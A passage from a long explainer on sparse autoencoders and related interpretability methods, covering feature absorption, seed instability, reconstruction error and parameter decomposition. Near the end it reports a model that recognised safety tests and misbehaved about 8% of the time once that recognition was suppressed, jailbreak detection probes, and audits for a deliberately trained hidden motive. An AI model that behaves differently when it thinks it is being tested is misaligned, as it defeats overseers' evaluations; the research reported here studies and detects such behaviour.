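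The example also assumes that every blue is equally strong. If the strengths of blue and square vary independently between 0 and 1, a single "blue square" latent can't match both. Its average squared error is 1/12, which brings its loss to 0.154, compared with 0.1 for separate latents. But adding "blue square" to the separate latents still lowers the penalty. For 0.9 blue and 0.6 square, the activations of the separate latents sum to 1.5, while 0.85 of "blue square" plus 0.3 of "blue" sums to only 1.15.

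A TopK SAE has no such penalty. If it can use two latents per input, "blue" and "square" are enough to reconstruct a blue square, and a separate "blue square" latent adds nothing. If it can use only one, it needs a latent for each combination. The number of latents an SAE can use at once can therefore matter as much as its total number of latents.

### A letter latent that skips "lion"

Combinations cause a particular problem when one feature implies another. For example, an SAE may learn a latent for words that begin with L, such as "lion", "lamp" and "letter". If it also learns a latent for "lion" whose direction includes part of the L direction, it can reconstruct "lion" with that one latent instead of two. The L latent then stops activating on "lion" but still activates on the other words. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this feature absorption. Someone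 who reads the passages that activate the L latent won't notice, because those passages all fit the label and the exceptions are among the passages where the latent is inactive.

A related problem is feature splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Splitting replaces the general latent, whereas absorption leaves it in place but it fails to activate on some inputs it should cover.

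First letters make a good test because the right answer is known for every word. Chanin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a word's first letter from one latent, then from two, and so on. If the classifier improves sharply when it gets a second latent, the SAE has split the letter between them. This happened for L but hardly at all for N. Among the SAEs they tested from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, sparser ones split features more often. SAEs that were sparser or had more latents also showed more absorption, as the stripes example would suggest.

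### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs are complete by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and added two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. If inserting a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the stitched SAE represents some information twice, and the new latent should replace an old one instead. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the team first sorted the larger SAE's latents by how closely each resembled its nearest match in the smaller SAE.

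Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them was for the phrase "make sure". On tokens that activated this latent, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's error was only 0.29 higher.

The error was still falling at the largest sizes, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, which suggests that even 49,152 latents were not a complete list. Some latents in the larger SAEs also resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble latents for both "blue" and "square".

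To look for such combinations, the team trained another SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries instead of on activations. It had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four of them to represent each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts such as scientists, famous people, German, and words that start with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

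The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The four best matches among 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so latents do share parts. But the remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A model could also use the attributes in some circuits and "Einstein" as a unit in others, as in Bushnaq's elephant example. So a latent that splits into meaningful parts is not necessarily the wrong unit.

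Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives canonical units and that researchers should pick a size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. Their experiments cover two language models and don't include SAEs as large as those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Nine runs on the same text

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested whether SAEs learn the same latents when they differ only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. They trained every SAE on the same text in the same order. An algorithm then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder's rows and once using the decoder's directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity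 of at least 0.7 each time.

Two SAEs trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of them. Two trained on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42%.

A proponent could reply that the model has a very long list of features and each SAE finds a random part of it, so two SAEs could share 42% of their latents without either being wrong. Seven more SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia provide a test of this. If each latent independently had a 42% chance of appearing in each of the other eight SAEs, only about 1% of latents would appear in none of them, but about 35% did. Some latents must therefore appear in almost every run, while others rarely recur.

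The isolated latents might be real but very rare features, or they might be accidents of training. Their interpretability scores were lower on average, but some were high. One latent, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It had a similarity of only 0.10 to the latent it was paired with in the other SAE. Each run therefore misses some directions that are easy to interpret.

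Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima. Training can get stuck at one of these because no small change would improve the result. If they are right, the disagreement shows that training is unreliable but leaves open whether a single best dictionary exists. The overlap grew with longer training, which supports their explanation, but it shrank when the SAEs had more latents or could use more of them at once.

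ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more across runs than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found an overlap of more than 90%. But overlap doesn't show that a dictionary is right, because a penalty that favours "blue square" could lead every run to the same wrong unit. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's output as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a universal list of features.

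### Right directions, wrong strengths

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when an SAE would recover the true features of activations built as in the toy model. They used a simpler SAE than usual, with no offsets, no sparsity penalty, and the same directions for encoding and decoding. If the features are arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons, an SAE with the true directions reaches the lowest possible loss.

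An SAE that has the right directions can still give the wrong strengths. In one example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension, so they partly cancel. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent. In another example, three features have directions 120° apart and strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE gives 0.3, 0 and 0.

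The SAE causes only some of these errors. In the first example, true strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation, so no method could tell the two cases apart. In the second, a better encoder could have returned 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which rebuild the activation exactly but still aren't the true strengths. Compressing three features into two dimensions lost the information needed to recover them.

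Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers every feature in the limit of extreme sparsity, when two features are almost never active together. Language models are probably far from that limit. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained used about 40 latents per token, and a model may have as many features active. Cui and colleagues conclude that full recovery is impossible under realistic sparsity, but their theorem doesn't show that SAEs do badly everywhere outside that limit. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a few dozen active features interfere with each other much less than three features in two dimensions do. In the team's test, with 200 artificial features in 20 dimensions, latents gradually mixed fewer features as the features became sparser.

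Another test with artificial data suggests that some of an SAE's error comes from its encoder rather than its dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) used 3,072 known directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. Keeping an SAE's dictionary fixed and computing the best code for each activation separately recovered the directions' true strengths better than the SAE's own encoder did.

### A theory of atoms

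Peng and colleagues make the strongest case that a true dictionary exists. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most K features, which they call atoms, from a fixed list. They prove that this list is the only efficient dictionary if the atoms occur in every combination of K, with freely varying strengths. Under those conditions, no other dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer than K active entries, and a dictionary with fewer entries in total must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. The coloured shapes don't contradict this theorem, because no shape is both red and blue and the strengths never vary.

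Real SAEs have too few latents to list every atom, and their reconstructions are never exact. The team therefore proves a second result, the "recovery principle". Let p be the share of inputs on which an atom is active. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m latents recovers every atom for which

p ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. As the dictionary grows, T(m) falls and the SAE recovers a longer list, starting with the most common atoms. The proof assumes that the SAE may use exactly K latents at once, that its error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible, and that no atom always accompanies another. A further theorem covers pairs such as L and "lion", where one atom implies the other.

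The number of atoms the theorem guarantees can be small. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, this number grows with the square root of the number of latents, so quadrupling the latents only doubles it. But SAEs trained on artificial data recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. The team trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on about 90 million text embeddings from each of two models, Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger SAEs. The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts should share directions, and they did, as described earlier.

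The remaining prediction is more surprising. General latents that disappear as a dictionary grows should come back when it grows further, alongside the specific ones. The team tested this with categories whose members are known: first letters of words, locations of cities, and groups of species. At every level of generality, single latents matched the categories best, on average, in one of the two largest SAEs. The latent for words that begin with "a" shows the whole sequence in the Gemini SAEs. The table gives the share of words with each beginning that activated it:

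| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the general latent's words. The largest SAE had both the general latent and the specific ones, but it could also use 128 latents at once, while the two smaller SAEs could use only 32. When the team let smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. Most of the splitting in this case therefore seems to come from a tight limit on active latents. This fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs split and absorb more.

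### Which latents are the combinations?

Peng and colleagues use "molecule" to mean a direction that mixes several atoms. They expect molecules wherever a dictionary is too small or too sparse, and think molecules explain splitting, polysemantic latents and clusters of similar latents. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents, for example, one latent responds to the word "transform", to the Transformers films and to electrical transformers. The largest SAE has separate latents for these.

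Leask and colleagues wrote latents from a large SAE as sums of directions like those in a small SAE, and concluded that the large SAE had learned combinations. Peng and colleagues instead wrote a latent from a small SAE as a sum of latents from a large one, and concluded that the small SAE had learned the combination. Both sums can be correct, because if "blue square" is "blue" plus "square", then "square" is also "blue square" minus "blue". One can't tell from the arithmetic which directions are atoms. The case for a mixture is stronger for the "transform" latent than for the Einstein latent, since films and electrical equipment have little in common except a word, whereas Einstein was a famous German-born scientist.

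Under the theory, Leask and colleagues' results could be explained by their SAEs using too few latents at once. Peng and colleagues explain the clusters in Anthropic's dictionaries in the same way. This explanation could be right, but if the theory's failures can be attributed to the wrong sparsity, researchers need an independent way to find the right one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that choosing it is an open practical problem.

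Their own results depend on this choice. The theory assumes the same number K at every dictionary size, but the main experiment raised the limit from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew. When the team retrained the SAEs with 4,096 latents and a limit of 128, the share of directions that reappeared in all larger SAEs fell from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron. A looser limit reduced splitting but also made dictionaries agree less, as Paulo and Belrose had found across seeds.

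### A stable core and an unstable tail

At first sight, a theory in which 70% of directions persist seems to conflict with a study in which seeds share only 30%. But Peng and colleagues also compared seeds, using the Gemini embeddings, and got similar results to Paulo and Belrose:

| Latents in the SAE | Matched in an SAE with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
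| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

As a dictionary grows, the share of its latents that reappear with another seed falls, but the number that reappear rises. Paulo and Belrose measured the share, while the recovery principle concerns only the number. Both findings fit a dictionary in which the set of latents that recur in most runs grows, but the rest of the dictionary grows faster. The two teams' percentages aren't directly comparable, because Paulo and Belrose required the encoder and decoder to agree, while Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions. The often-quoted 70% also comes from one favourable dictionary size. At 32,768 latents, less than half of the directions persisted in both embedding models.

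The seed results therefore count against the claim that a whole dictionary lists the model's units, though its core still might. A researcher can't tell from one SAE whether an interesting latent belongs to the core, but can check by training a few more.

Persistence, like agreement between datasets, may come from the text and not from anything the model learned. In the larger SAEs, latents that were active more often were much more likely to persist. The theory predicts this, but common words and topics could have the same effect in any network.

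The result is also limited because it comes from embedding models, whose embeddings are finished outputs. A search engine compares whole embeddings, and no later layer has to pick out "jazz" or "potatoes" and compute something with it. A stable direction in an embedding may therefore describe the text well without being a unit in any computation. The residual stream, by contrast, also carries intermediate results that later layers use, and these may include things like Smith's loop counter that match no topic in the text. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test.

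### Atomic for a purpose

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define atomic units by what an explanation needs. They want each latent to stand for one concept and each concept to have one latent, so that someone can say which concepts contributed to a model's output. This gives them five criteria:

- no two latents do the same job
- no concept is missing
- each latent has a single meaning
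- no latent is permanently inactive
- only a few latents are active on any one input

These criteria overlap with those for canonical units, but Zhang and Wang judge a latent against a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail. "Vehicle" could be a single unit in an explanation of traffic laws and a mixture in an explanation of engine repair. Several dictionaries could therefore meet the criteria, each for its own purpose, and none would have to be the one the model itself uses.

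An evaluation of hundreds of SAEs found a problem with ordinary averages, which count every latent equally. It measured each latent's dominance, its share of the total latent activity on an input. In SAEs with thousands of latents, the ten that were active most often typically accounted for 7.8% of the activity, and in some SAEs for more than 30%. The most dominant latents were harder to interpret than others and more often had near-duplicates in the same dictionary.

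A plain average of interpretability scores gives almost no weight to the few latents that dominate the activity. If ten latents out of 10,000 score 0.5 and the rest score 0.9, the average is about 0.90. If those ten account for 30% of the activity, an average weighted by activity is only 0.78. Zhang and Wang therefore propose a score that takes dominance into account.

Dominant latents also complicate the idea of a stable core. Although rare latents were the least likely to recur across seeds, Paulo and Belrose found that many unmatched latents were active more often than those that appeared in all nine SAEs. Frequent activation may help a direction recur only up to a point, and the few latents that contribute most to a reconstruction may be neither stable nor easy to interpret. Making an SAE sparser doesn't obviously help. Zhang and Wang found that sparser SAEs tend to depend more on their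 dominant latents, and they leave open whether stronger sparsity separates activations into finer units or mainly suppresses the weaker latents.

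## Do the latents capture what the model computes, and does usefulness settle the matter?

Whatever an SAE suppresses or never learns ends up in its reconstruction error. To see how much this error matters, researchers replace one layer's activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

### Why 97% can be a poor score

Papers often report the result as a percentage called "loss recovered":

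loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is its loss when researchers set the whole activation to zero. Bricken and colleagues' figures of 79% and 94.5% were of this kind, though they zeroed only an MLP block. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model does far more damage, because it erases everything the earlier layers did. The model may then do no better than if it gave 50,000 tokens equal probability, which means a loss of 10.8, and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

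The scale is also misleading because loss gets harder to lower as a model improves. Going from 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more training than going from 5.0 to 4.5, so even a small rise can cancel most of a good model's training. Suppose that a model has a loss of 2.0, that zeroing raises it to 11, and that each tenfold cut in training compute would add 0.3:

| Loss with the SAE | Loss recovered | Share of compute that gives the same loss |
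|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 98.9% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 96.7% | 10% |
| 2.6 | 93.3% | 1% |

In 2024 Bushnaq argued that researchers should measure the performance a model loses when an SAE is inserted as an equivalent loss of training compute. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a residual stream usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best figure he knew of was 10%, for OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE. His estimates were rough because few papers gave the numbers needed to convert lost performance into compute. They also covered only one SAE at a single layer. Tracing a circuit through a model takes several SAEs, which together may do more damage.

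Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, note that SAEs trained with the language model's own gradients still raise its loss significantly. They instead fine-tuned the language model around a finished SAE. This can reduce the added loss, but the fine-tuned model has learned to work with the latents, so it is weak evidence of whether the original model used them. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one earlier method with a published compute figure, the same 10% for GPT-4.

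A large model might get most common predictions right with a small part of its circuits, so an SAE could miss most of what the model computes and still raise the loss only a little. Even if the resulting loss matches that of a model trained with 10% of the compute, it doesn't follow that the SAE has captured 10% of the features.

### What the leftover error could be

The error may consist of features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, most of them rare, which a larger dictionary would pick up. Some of the error may instead be structure that doesn't fit into any sparse dictionary, such as a curved concept or a property present on every token.

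The way the error shrinks gives a clue. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* points out that Gao and colleagues' results fit best if the error for n latents has the form

error = e + c · n^(−a)

The second term falls towards zero as the dictionary grows, but e stays the same. Suppose e is 10% of the variance, and the second term is also 10% at 16,000 latents and halves with every tenfold increase in the number of latents. The total error is then 20% at 16,000 latents and still about 11% at 16 million.

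An error floor like this would count against the idea that SAEs only need to get bigger. But it is inferred from a curve fitted over a limited range of sizes, and a very long tail of rare features could produce a similar curve. The encoder's mistakes would also add to the floor, even if the dictionary were perfect. Noise that the model ignores could contribute too, though it can't explain why the model gets worse when the error is missing. *Decomposing the Dark Matter* removed some of the error with linear transformations of the SAE outputs from earlier layers, so at least that part has structure.

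### Latents that are active all the time

SAEs learn latents even for some properties that should be hard for them to capture. Many SAEs contain "dense" latents, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and researchers had often suspected that these were accidents of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They zeroed out the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents in every activation, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The density therefore comes from the model's activations.

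Most of the densest latents come in pairs with opposite directions. Each pair represents a single quantity that varies along one line in the model's activation space and can be positive or negative. The SAE needs two latents for this because a latent can't be negative, and one of the two is active most of the time.

Showing that the model uses a dense direction requires an intervention. The paper's best example is a pair of latents that regulates how confident the predictions are. The pair's direction lies mostly in a part of the residual stream that has almost no effect through the final output matrix, so it barely changes any token's score directly. But it makes the stream's vector longer, and because the model rescales that vector to a standard length before computing the scores, the vector's other components shrink, and the scores shrink with them. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2,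 the first gets 88% of their combined probability. Halving both scores reduces its share to 73%. When Sun and colleagues removed this direction, the predictions became more confident, and the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. Much like Smith's loop counter, such a latent has a specific function but doesn't represent a topic. Other latents in the same part of the stream had almost no effect when removed.

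Other dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant to nearly every prediction. A few dense directions among thousands of sparse ones are consistent with the premise that only a few features are active at once.

The latents that Sun and colleagues call context-binding are a bigger problem for the premise that each feature has a single meaning. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with such pairs pushed the model's continuation towards whichever idea the latent had been associated with in that text. A language model judged 2% to 5% of the results unclear when it had examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. These latents may work like a register that holds the current topic. Sun and colleagues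 can't rule out that each has one constant meaning too abstract for people to name.

### A matching direction that does nothing

In toy models, where the features are known, researchers usually count a feature as recovered if some latent's direction has a high cosine similarity to it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) checked whether recovered features also pass causal tests. The toy network had 8 dimensions and represented 22 of its 32 features well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, matched each feature to a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, and then ablated the matched latents and steered with them.

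In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were causally inert, meaning they were never active when their feature was present, compared with 2 of the 22 in a well-trained SAE. Some inert latents had a cosine of almost exactly 1.

This is possible because the decoder sets a latent's direction, while the encoder determines when it is active. Bal found two causes. In a TopK SAE, a latent with the right direction can repeatedly miss the top k because other latents have higher activations. The other cause involves features with opposite directions. Suppose feature A points along d and feature B along −d. A latent with direction d is active on A, but it also counts as a perfect match for B because the usual score ignores the sign of the cosine. When B is present, the encoder produces a negative number, which ReLU turns into zero. Ablating the latent therefore does nothing to B, and a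 monitor that relies on the latent misses B. Yet subtracting d from the activation strengthens B, so the latent's direction can be used to steer B even though the latent can't detect it.

A test that took the sign into account would have excluded this second kind of mismatch, so part of the result reflects lenient scoring. The rest comes mostly from an SAE in poor condition, and Bal presents the toy figures as a calibration for an easy case, not an estimate for real models. In a small check on a real model, Bal looked for 83 concepts in a published GPT-2 SAE and found matching latents for 7, of which 1 was inert. With so few cases, the true share of inert matches could be below 1% or above 50%.

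Passing such a test doesn't make a latent a unit either. In the earlier example, the latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) stood for the whole activation (3, 4). Subtracting 4.5 times that direction leaves (0.3, 0.4). If the model uses the two numbers separately, this weakens both of its real features by 90%, so the latent has a large causal effect even though the model never uses it as a single feature.

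### Looking for units in the weights

Parameter decomposition, which Linsefors used as evidence about neurons, is also an alternative to SAEs. As Goodfire puts the case for it, reading a model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them. The version that Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026 splits each weight matrix W into simple pieces plus a small remainder:

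W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. Training looks for pieces that meet four conditions:

- together with the remainder, they add up to the original weights
- as few as possible matter on any one input
- one can remove the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output
- each piece is as simple as possible

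A second network estimates how much each piece matters on each token. Training removes random amounts of the pieces estimated not to matter, and searches for the removals that would do the most harm.

The third condition is strict enough to include pieces whose effects cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so they would count as unimportant under a more lenient test. Removing only one shifts the score by 5, so both count as important under the third condition.

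The same condition discourages splitting one mechanism into several pieces. If a mechanism for words that begin with L were split into pieces for "lion", "lamp" and "letter", each producing the mechanism's full output, the three might all read nearly the same direction. In that case, the search can switch the other two back on when the word is "lion", making the output about three times too strong. An SAE isn't tested this way, because its inactive latents stay at zero.

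Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to 38,912 pieces when they decomposed their small four-layer language model, but the decomposition used only about 10,000, and each token needed 205 on average. When they doubled the number allowed, the number used stayed about the same, while the transcoders used for comparison kept adding latents. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents, once the team ignored cases where a piece mattered only slightly. The decomposition also reconstructed the model's behaviour with fewer active parts than the transcoders did, though this advantage largely disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective.

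How much of the model survives depends on which pieces one keeps:

| What runs in place of the model | Loss | Share of training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

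The last two rows are the nearest equivalent of running a model on a few active latents, and their results are close to GPT-4's 10%. The comparison is rough because the GPT-4 SAE replaced one layer of a very large model, while this decomposition replaces nearly all of a very small one.

The team also used the method to study single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six pieces were enough to raise that to 0.895, and they had a simple interpretation, in which one path carries the femaleness of "princess" forward and another responds to the verb. But when the researchers searched for harmful ways to switch the excluded pieces back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit chosen to withstand the search had 150 pieces, and the probability still dropped to 0.443. Many published circuits, whether made of neurons or latents, have never been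 tested this way, so they may leave out much of what the model does.

The decomposition as a whole isn't very robust yet. Its output still resembled the model's after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, but not after 160. Full robustness may be the wrong goal, because a search can also exploit random interference from circuits unrelated to the input. Some pieces also lack a single clear meaning. One on the path from "princess" is active on female names and words about women, but also in scientific text.

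Parameter decomposition drops several of the SAE's assumptions. It doesn't require an activation to be a sum of features, so it can handle Bushnaq's elephant example. One piece can read the "elephant" direction and another the "large" direction, without dividing the activation between them. A group of pieces can also form a mechanism that spans several dimensions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, proposes to solve the problem of defining a feature by describing models in terms of mechanisms instead.

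The method used by Bushnaq and colleagues still assumes that a model uses only a small part of itself on any input, and that the right description is a short one. They write that they have no general measure of how simple a computation is. They use pieces that read and write one direction each, with an extra penalty on pieces that matter often, and have no reason to think this choice is the best one. A critic could therefore ask how much of the result comes from the penalty, as critics already ask about latents. The number of pieces stays the same when the limit doubles, which is a better answer than there is for SAEs so far, but this result comes from small models.

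### SAEs as tools

Many researchers who still use SAEs don't claim that latents are a model's true units. On this view, latents can be useful even if the boundaries between them are arbitrary, so researchers should judge SAEs by what they help people do.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried this in 2025. Their task was to detect requests with harmful intent, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They expected a classifier based on a few latents to ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar requests than a linear probe that uses the whole activation.

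The training set had 4,046 prompts. Another 3,850 came from different datasets and used jailbreaks that the classifiers had not met. Some prompts looked harmful without being so, such as one that asks how many words a dangerous request contains. The team mostly worked with layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. These were the results:

- The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
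- The best single latent couldn't even fit the training set.
- About 20 latents together fitted the training set and did well on similar prompts, but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the SAE on chats closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.
- A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction was also significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activation.

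The latents did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The team then removed these differences, which probably helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have relied on them.

Another group got similar results on many more tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025) compared classifiers in difficult conditions where SAEs should have an advantage. SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to the methods a system could choose from didn't consistently improve its results. The researchers could also find accidental patterns and bad data about as well without SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say promising results misled them several times until they found a strong enough simple method to compare with. They add that an SAE's reconstruction loss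 may be a poor guide to how well it does on such tasks.

DeepMind's team moved most of its effort away from SAEs and explained why in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had measured progress by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. Zero error would have been valuable, but nobody could say what a slightly lower error made possible. The team now favours tasks with a measurable outcome, and simple methods unless they fail. In one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in a safety test, partly because it could recognise tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs didn't do better than the simple vector.

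The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for. Unlike a linear probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples, so researchers don't have to think of a concept before they can find it. Researchers have used SAEs to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In this role a latent only has to suggest a hypothesis, which people can then test by other means, so a misleading latent wastes some time but does no lasting harm. Work on the method continues. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on turn-averaged SAEs that describes SAEs as "a valuable tool".

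Some researchers distrust the pragmatic standard. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers keep only the methods that beat simple alternatives on a metric, they will end up with methods that score well but don't necessarily produce understanding. DeepMind's team anticipated this objection and answered that a task can itself test understanding, for example by asking researchers to find a hidden goal without knowing what it is.

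### Describing an activation in sentences

A dictionary may not be necessary for discovery. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that replaces the list of latents with ordinary text. It uses two modified copies of the language model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

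The method keeps the SAE's idea of passing an activation through a bottleneck that people can read. It assumes that language can express what matters in an activation, but it doesn't use fixed directions, limit how many are active or assume that concepts combine by addition.

Anthropic tested it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor had to find the motive without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

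The descriptions are sometimes wrong. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Readers can catch such errors by checking the conversation, but they have no similar record for checking claims about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. A description that merely repeated the input could also help the second copy rebuild the activation without explaining anything, because that copy can imitate how the model processes text. The method also takes far more computation than an SAE, since it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, while an SAE needs one matrix multiplication.

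### From usefulness to units, and back

Passing the test in the chocolate experiment would not show that activations are made of an SAE's latents, just as the experiment does not show that they are made of sentences. A latent is useful if it reliably correlates with something people care about, and it can do so without being a unit of meaning in the model. The imaginary network draws animals from fifty numbers, but a "giraffe" latent would still be an excellent way to count requests for giraffes. Similarly, the latents that revealed the formatting of DeepMind's prompts would have been just as helpful if the model had not used the brackets.

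An SAE can also fail at a practical task even if superposition is true and every latent is correct. Suppose a model has no single feature for harmful intent, but a hundred features for weapons, fraud, malware and so on, each present in a different 1% of harmful requests. A perfect SAE has one latent for each feature. The best latent detects 1% of harmful requests and the best twenty detect 20%, while a linear probe can combine all hundred directions and detect every request. DeepMind's team itself mentions that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept.

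But this explanation doesn't account for why DeepMind's linear probe did worse on reconstructions than on the original activations. In the example, the reconstruction still contains all hundred directions, so a linear probe should work equally well on both. The worse result means that the SAE lost relevant information or made it harder to use, which is evidence that the dictionary was incomplete or the encoder inaccurate. It is only weak evidence against superposition, because a poor SAE would fail in the same way on a model full of sparse features.

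DeepMind's team gives more weight to the overall pattern of results than to its own experiment. Other groups had found that SAEs did no better than simpler methods at steering models or making them forget dangerous knowledge, and the clearest successes were on narrow tasks. The team argues that if latents were close to the concepts a model uses, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs outperform simpler methods. This is reasonable evidence against the most ambitious claims for current SAEs, since people who believed those claims expected such successes. The evidence is weaker if latents could match the model's concepts without producing those successes. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few latents would cope better with unfamiliar prompts, but by the time it published the results, it was less sure that even good SAEs would have this advantage.
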